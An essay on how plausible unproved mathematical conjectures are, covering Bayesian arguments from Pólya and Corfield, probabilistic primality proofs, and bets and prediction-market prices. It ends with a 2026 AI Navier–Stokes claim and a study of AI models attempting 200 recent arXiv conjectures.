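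The pattern assumes that we learn only that B is true. Corfield gives a counterexample. Every multiple of 4 is even, so learning that an unknown number is even should make it more likely to be a multiple of 4. But if we learn this by learning that the number is 2 or 6, the probability that it is a multiple of 4 falls to 0.

Pólya claimed only that the *direction* of a change is the same for everyone. He thought its size could reasonably differ between people with the same evidence, even between two mathematicians with similar training. One reason for his caution was a miscalculation. He calculated a 1 in 180 chance that Neptune would appear within one degree of its predicted place on the ecliptic, the path along which the planets move. He then took 1/180 as P(B) in the formula above, with Newton's theory as A. The result is below 1 only if Newton's theory had a probability below 1/180 beforehand,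 which is absurd for such a successful theory.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes found the mistake. 1/180 is the probability of the observation if Newton's theory is *false* and there is one more planet somewhere on the ecliptic. Someone who gave the theory a probability of 0.9 already expected to see Neptune near the predicted place. The observation multiplies her odds by 180, from 9 to 1 to 1,620 to 1, which raises her probability to 0.9994. Jaynes believed that rational agents with the same information should always assign the same probability.

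His correction makes it possible to calculate, but the result still depends on the alternative one has in mind. Euler's formula says that for a solid such as a cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. The icosahedron, with 12 corners, 30 edges and 20 faces, satisfies it. Pólya reckoned that about 1 in 60 triples of numbers from 1 to 30 would do so by chance, which multiplies the odds on the formula by 60. Corfield objects that a solid must have at least one and a half times as many edges as corners, and at least one and a half times as many edges as faces. With 30 edges, that leaves from 4 to 20 corners and from 4 to 20 faces, and 9 of those 289 combinations fit the formula, so the factor is only about 32. For someone who started at odds of 10 to 1 against the formula, a factor of 60 gives a price of 0.86, and a factor of 32 gives 0.76.

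Sometimes the evidence is so strong that such differences stop mattering. The j-function comes from nineteenth-century work on curves, and its expansion has the coefficients 196884, 21493760 and 864299970. The "monster" is an enormous group, a structure that describes symmetries, and it acts on spaces whose dimensions include 1, 196883, 21296876 and 842609326. When John McKay noticed that 196884 = 196883 + 1, people told him he was talking nonsense. But the next coefficient is 21296876 + 196883 + 1, and the third is also a simple sum of the monster's dimensions. Corfield says that by then a connection was nearly certain, and Richard Borcherds later found it. If we suppose that the sums would arise by chance only one time in a million, a sceptic who began at 0.001 moves to 0.999, and someone who began at 0.5 ends even closer to 1.

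Corfield presented the same numbers to an audience of non-mathematicians, who were not impressed. He explains that a mathematician knows it is natural to add these dimensions, sometimes more than once, while an outsider suspects that the sums are contrived. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on training, as Pólya said.

The Riemann hypothesis has far more confirmed cases and remains in doubt. It says that all the zeros of a certain function lie on one line, apart from a regular series of zeros that everyone understands. By 2001, computers had confirmed this for the first 1.5 billion zeros on one side of the axis. Corfield splits the plausibility of the hypothesis into two factors:

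P(all zeros lie on the line) = P(100 per cent lie on it) × P(all lie on it, given that 100 per cent do).

The two factors differ because, among infinitely many zeros, the share on the line could approach 100 per cent even if there were exceptions. The computed zeros can push the first factor close to 1. The second has to be estimated from how often, among similar functions, a pattern that held for so long turned out to have no exceptions. Someone who thinks of successes might say nine times in ten, while someone who remembers li(x) might say six. The second factor therefore still depends on the choice of class, and computing more zeros can't improve it.

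Corfield quotes the mathematician Christopher Deninger, who thinks the best reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis is an analogy with a version that André Weil proved in 1940 for a different but related family of functions. There is no obvious way to turn this analogy into a number, and Corfield does not insist on one. He thinks a Bayesian approach is worthwhile if it raises good questions about how mathematicians reason. His account is a good answer to anyone who says that evidence short of proof has no place in mathematics, but it doesn't show that Goldbach's conjecture has one correct price.

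### Theorems published with a probability

Doron Zeilberger went much further in 1993, imagining a paper from about 2100 whose abstract would give Goldbach's conjecture a probability of more than 0.99999, in some well-defined sense. He called such results semi-rigorous and thought mathematicians might come to accept them. MacFie comments that semi-rigorous results would perhaps be useful only if some plausibilities are objective.

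For primality, something close to Zeilberger's abstract is already possible. If a number is composite, at least about half of the smaller numbers are "witnesses", meaning that a quick calculation with any one of them shows that the number is composite. Standard tests pick a smaller number at random, so a composite number passes each test at most about half the time. For a random hundred-digit number, the starting price is 1/230, or odds of 229 to 1 against its being prime. Each pass at least doubles the odds in favour, so 25 passes bring the price above 0.99999. The prime number theorem justifies the starting price, and the tester's own random choices justify the doubling. Nobody has a comparable starting price for Goldbach's conjecture, or a random test that a false conjecture would fail half the time.

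Mathematicians are reluctant to accept even the primality test as a proof. The philosopher Don Fallis looked for differences between deductive and probabilistic proofs as sources of knowledge and found none that held up. Corfield argues in Bayesian terms that if an expert is very certain of a result, it shouldn't matter to someone who relies on her whether her certainty comes from a ten-thousand-page proof or from random tests.

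Kenny Easwaran defended the mathematicians in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). An ordinary proof is *transferable*, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by going through its steps. A list of 25 numbers that failed to reveal a factor is not transferable. Many such lists exist for some composite numbers, and an author could have picked one on purpose, so the reader has to trust that the choice was random. She can run the test again with her own random numbers, but then she is relying on a new experiment rather than on the published text. Easwaran's argument explains why journals might refuse a probabilistic proof, but the tester's own confidence may still be entirely justified.

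MacFie raises a different practical objection, that doubt accumulates. Mathematicians build long chains of results and expect the last to be as certain as the first. If each result has an independent chance of being wrong, confidence in the whole chain falls as follows.

| Price of each result | Chain of 10 | Chain of 100 | Chain of 1,000 | Chain of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
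| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

At Zeilberger's level it would take about 69,000 results to bring the price down to one half, so the objection is much stronger against looser standards than against his. It also applies to ordinary proofs, which can contain mistakes. David Hume observed that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he rereads it, and again when his friends approve. However, rereading a proof can reveal a mistake, while a probability of 0.99999 gives no way to check whether a particular result is one of the rare false ones.

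The table also assumes independence, which is often wrong. If a hundred theorems all rest on the Riemann hypothesis and someone gives it a plausibility of 0.9, the chance that all hundred hold is still about 0.9, provided the rest of each proof is sound. Mathematicians who write "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" confine the doubt to that one assumption and don't have to put a number on it.

### Polls and wagers

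Many decisions in mathematics need only a rough idea of how likely something is. Before anyone had proved that one cannot square the circle with ruler and compasses, the French Academy of Sciences refused to examine the many attempts amateurs sent in. According to Corfield's reconstruction, the Academy had to multiply the chance that the construction was possible by the chance that an unknown author would have found it. Both were tiny, so the decision would have been the same whether the product was one in a thousand or one in a million.

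Polls don't give an exact plausibility either. In William Gasarch's polls of computer scientists, the share who thought that P ≠ NP was 61 per cent in 2002, 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. These shares are not plausibilities, because every respondent could have voted for P ≠ NP while giving it a plausibility of only 0.6. The rise is still interesting, because nobody proved or refuted the conjecture in the meantime.

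Mathematicians sometimes bet on conjectures. Don Zagier bet Enrico Bombieri two bottles of Bordeaux that the Riemann hypothesis was false, and handed over the wine after computers had found that the first 300 million zeros were on the critical line. The hypothesis is still open, so the bet was settled only on zeros that a computer could check. In the late 1980s, Noga Alon and Peter Sarnak bet on whether nearly all or hardly any large random networks of a certain type are "Ramanujan", or as well connected as such networks can be. In a preprint of December 2024, Jiaoyang Huang, Theo McKenzie and Horng-Tzer Yau gave a proof that the share is about 69 per cent, which would make both of them wrong.

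Even a bet with stated odds may reveal little about how plausible the bettor finds a conjecture. Rosenkrantz wrote in 1977 that it would be quite rational to accept odds of 100 to 1 on the twin prime conjecture, staking 100 dollars for a return of 10,000. This commits him only to a price of at least 0.01, so someone who thought the conjecture was probably false could take the same bet.

### Market prices before 2026

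Forecasting sites collect prices from many people, but many of their questions are about whether somebody will solve a problem by a certain date. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven "Millennium" problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In January 2025, 182 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* gave a combined probability of 58 per cent. Three months later, the price on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* was 47 per cent, although its deadline was later, in 2030. The two figures aren't strictly incoherent, since they were recorded three months apart and Manifold required a proof that the Institute recognised.

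One commenter on Manifold counted about 500 "problem-years" with a single solution. For six open problems over seven more years, that rate gives 6 × 7/500, or 8.4 per cent. The market price was more than five times as high because the traders put these problems in a different class or thought progress was speeding up. Another user mentioned a second market on the same question with a different price and invited people to make a Dutch book.

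Prices on whether a statement is *true* are rarer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and another Millennium problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Metaculus' *Ultraviolet Catastrophes and Turbulence*, written several years before 2026, gave smoothness a probability of about 35 per cent. It pointed out that known limits on the energy of a fluid can't rule out a blow-up in three dimensions, and that Terence Tao had constructed one for a simplified version of the equations in 2016.

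The same essay calls it possible but unlikely that the answer depends on whether space is infinite or closes up on itself. Yet the combined forecast for this on Metaculus' *Will the existence and smoothness properties of the Navier-Stokes equations* (2021) was 49.2 per cent in July 2025. Only nine people had contributed, and they have little reason to refine their forecasts because the question stays open until the end of 2120.

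Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists a market, which attracted 21 traders, on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, false or unprovable from the standard axioms. The categories overlap because a computation could confirm any zero off the critical line, so if the axioms can't settle the hypothesis, it is true. A trader who believed that no proof exists could not tell from the question alone which answer to buy.

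### What the Navier–Stokes claim did to the prices

In June 2026, 67 traders on a market that Accrue also lists put the probability of someone solving the Navier–Stokes problem by 2030 at 27 per cent. Three months later, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had proved that a fluid at rest can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it.

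The Institute's official description of the problem includes four statements, and proving any one of them would count as an answer. OpenAI claims to have proved two that allow an outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, most mathematicians study the fluid without a force. The Metaculus essay was also about the version without a force, so its 35 per cent forecast would not be settled even if OpenAI's proof is correct.

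Other contracts would treat the result differently. The 27 per cent market would presumably pay, since its question was whether the problem would be solved. But the terms on Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* require an official award for a positive proof and normally exclude disproofs, and OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The same proof could therefore make one ticket pay in full and another pay nothing, while a third stayed open. None of these prices measures how plausible mathematicians thought a blow-up was.

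OpenAI also published a version of the proof that its model GPT-6 Astra had formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions as written, but people still have to confirm that those definitions express the official problem. NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*, written shortly after the announcement, says that further verification by mathematicians is still to come.

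### Two hundred conjectures from recent papers

Famous problems are a poor sample of conjectures. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted to the preprint site arXiv since February 2026, and used a language model to remove those that weren't really open. They then chose 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each. Three of OpenAI's models tried in turn to prove or refute these conjectures, each working on those the earlier models had left unresolved.

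| Attempt | Model | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 |
| All | | 70 | 55 |

The models offered answers for 125 of the 200 conjectures, and 56 per cent of the answers were counterexamples. This does not establish that a newly published conjecture is slightly more likely to be false than true, because no expert checked the answers. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as a rate of newly solved problems. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each answer, and 84 per cent were approved, but the copy may miss the same errors as the original.

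Many of the counterexamples also relied on loose wording, such as the trivial group, which has a single element, and a graph with a single point. A specialist would normally assume that the conjecture excluded such cases. Some of the models' answers even included an amendment to the statement that would rule out the counterexample. If half of the 70 counterexamples were of this kind, and the intended conjectures remained open, only 35 of the remaining 90 answers would be refutations, or 39 per cent. So the price of a conjecture also depends on whether the ticket refers to the statement as printed or as the author meant it.

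The 75 unresolved conjectures add even more uncertainty. If every proposed answer were right, the share of true conjectures in the sample could range from 27.5 per cent, if all 75 are false, to 65 per cent, if all are true. We can't safely assume that the unresolved conjectures resemble the resolved ones. Counterexamples made up about 60 per cent of the answers at the first attempt but only 35 per cent at the third, although the third produced just 17 answers. Easy refutations seem to come early, so the conjectures that remain unresolved may be true more often.

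A conjecture's age matters for the same reason. An author may publish a conjecture after little work on it, and at least nine of those in the sample already had a proof in a later preprint. A price based on this sample would be a reasonable starting point for a conjecture published last month, but less so for Goldbach's, which remains open after centuries of attempts. Old conjectures can also turn out to be false. Jenne and colleagues mention 2026 disproofs of the Jacobian conjecture and of Paul Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, though they don't say how far other mathematicians have checked these disproofs.

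### How to test the prices

To find out whether people can price conjectures well, we would need many conjectures that people priced before anyone settled them. The study by Jenne and colleagues comes close in one respect, because a language model scored every conjecture beforehand, but it scored how soon someone might solve the conjecture, not whether it was true. The scores were slightly informative, averaging 0.34 for conjectures that were later proved and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved.

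About a hundred settled, largely independent conjectures would usually be enough to test calibration at moderate prices, for example to distinguish someone whose "90 per cent" conjectures are true 90 per cent of the time from someone who is right about them only 80 per cent of the time. Testing a price like Zeilberger's 0.99999 would take far more. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one such claim in 100,000 is false, we would need about 300,000 of them, all settled and all true.

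The harder problem is that the conjectures mathematicians settle aren't a random sample. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 conjectures a plausibility of 0.7, and 70 of them are true. Over ten years, mathematicians prove 10 of the true ones and refute 20 of the false ones, because counterexamples are easier to find. Only a third of the settled conjectures are then true, so the forecaster looks badly overconfident even though she was perfectly calibrated on the full 100.

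One remedy is to use questions that already have an answer. In the First Proof project, which Jenne and colleagues describe, mathematicians contributed research questions that they had solved but not yet published. Forecasters could price such statements, mixed with false ones, and immediately learn which are true. The project is still too small for this, with only two batches of ten questions, and statements that somebody has managed to prove are not representative of conjectures in general.

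A large enough record would show that some people or rules assign plausibilities to conjectures better than others, which would answer the sceptic who thinks the numbers are meaningless. But it might not determine a correct plausibility for Goldbach's conjecture, because two rules with equally good records could assign it 0.9 and 0.99. To choose between them, we would have to compare their results on conjectures like Goldbach's, and mathematicians could reasonably disagree about which ones those are.
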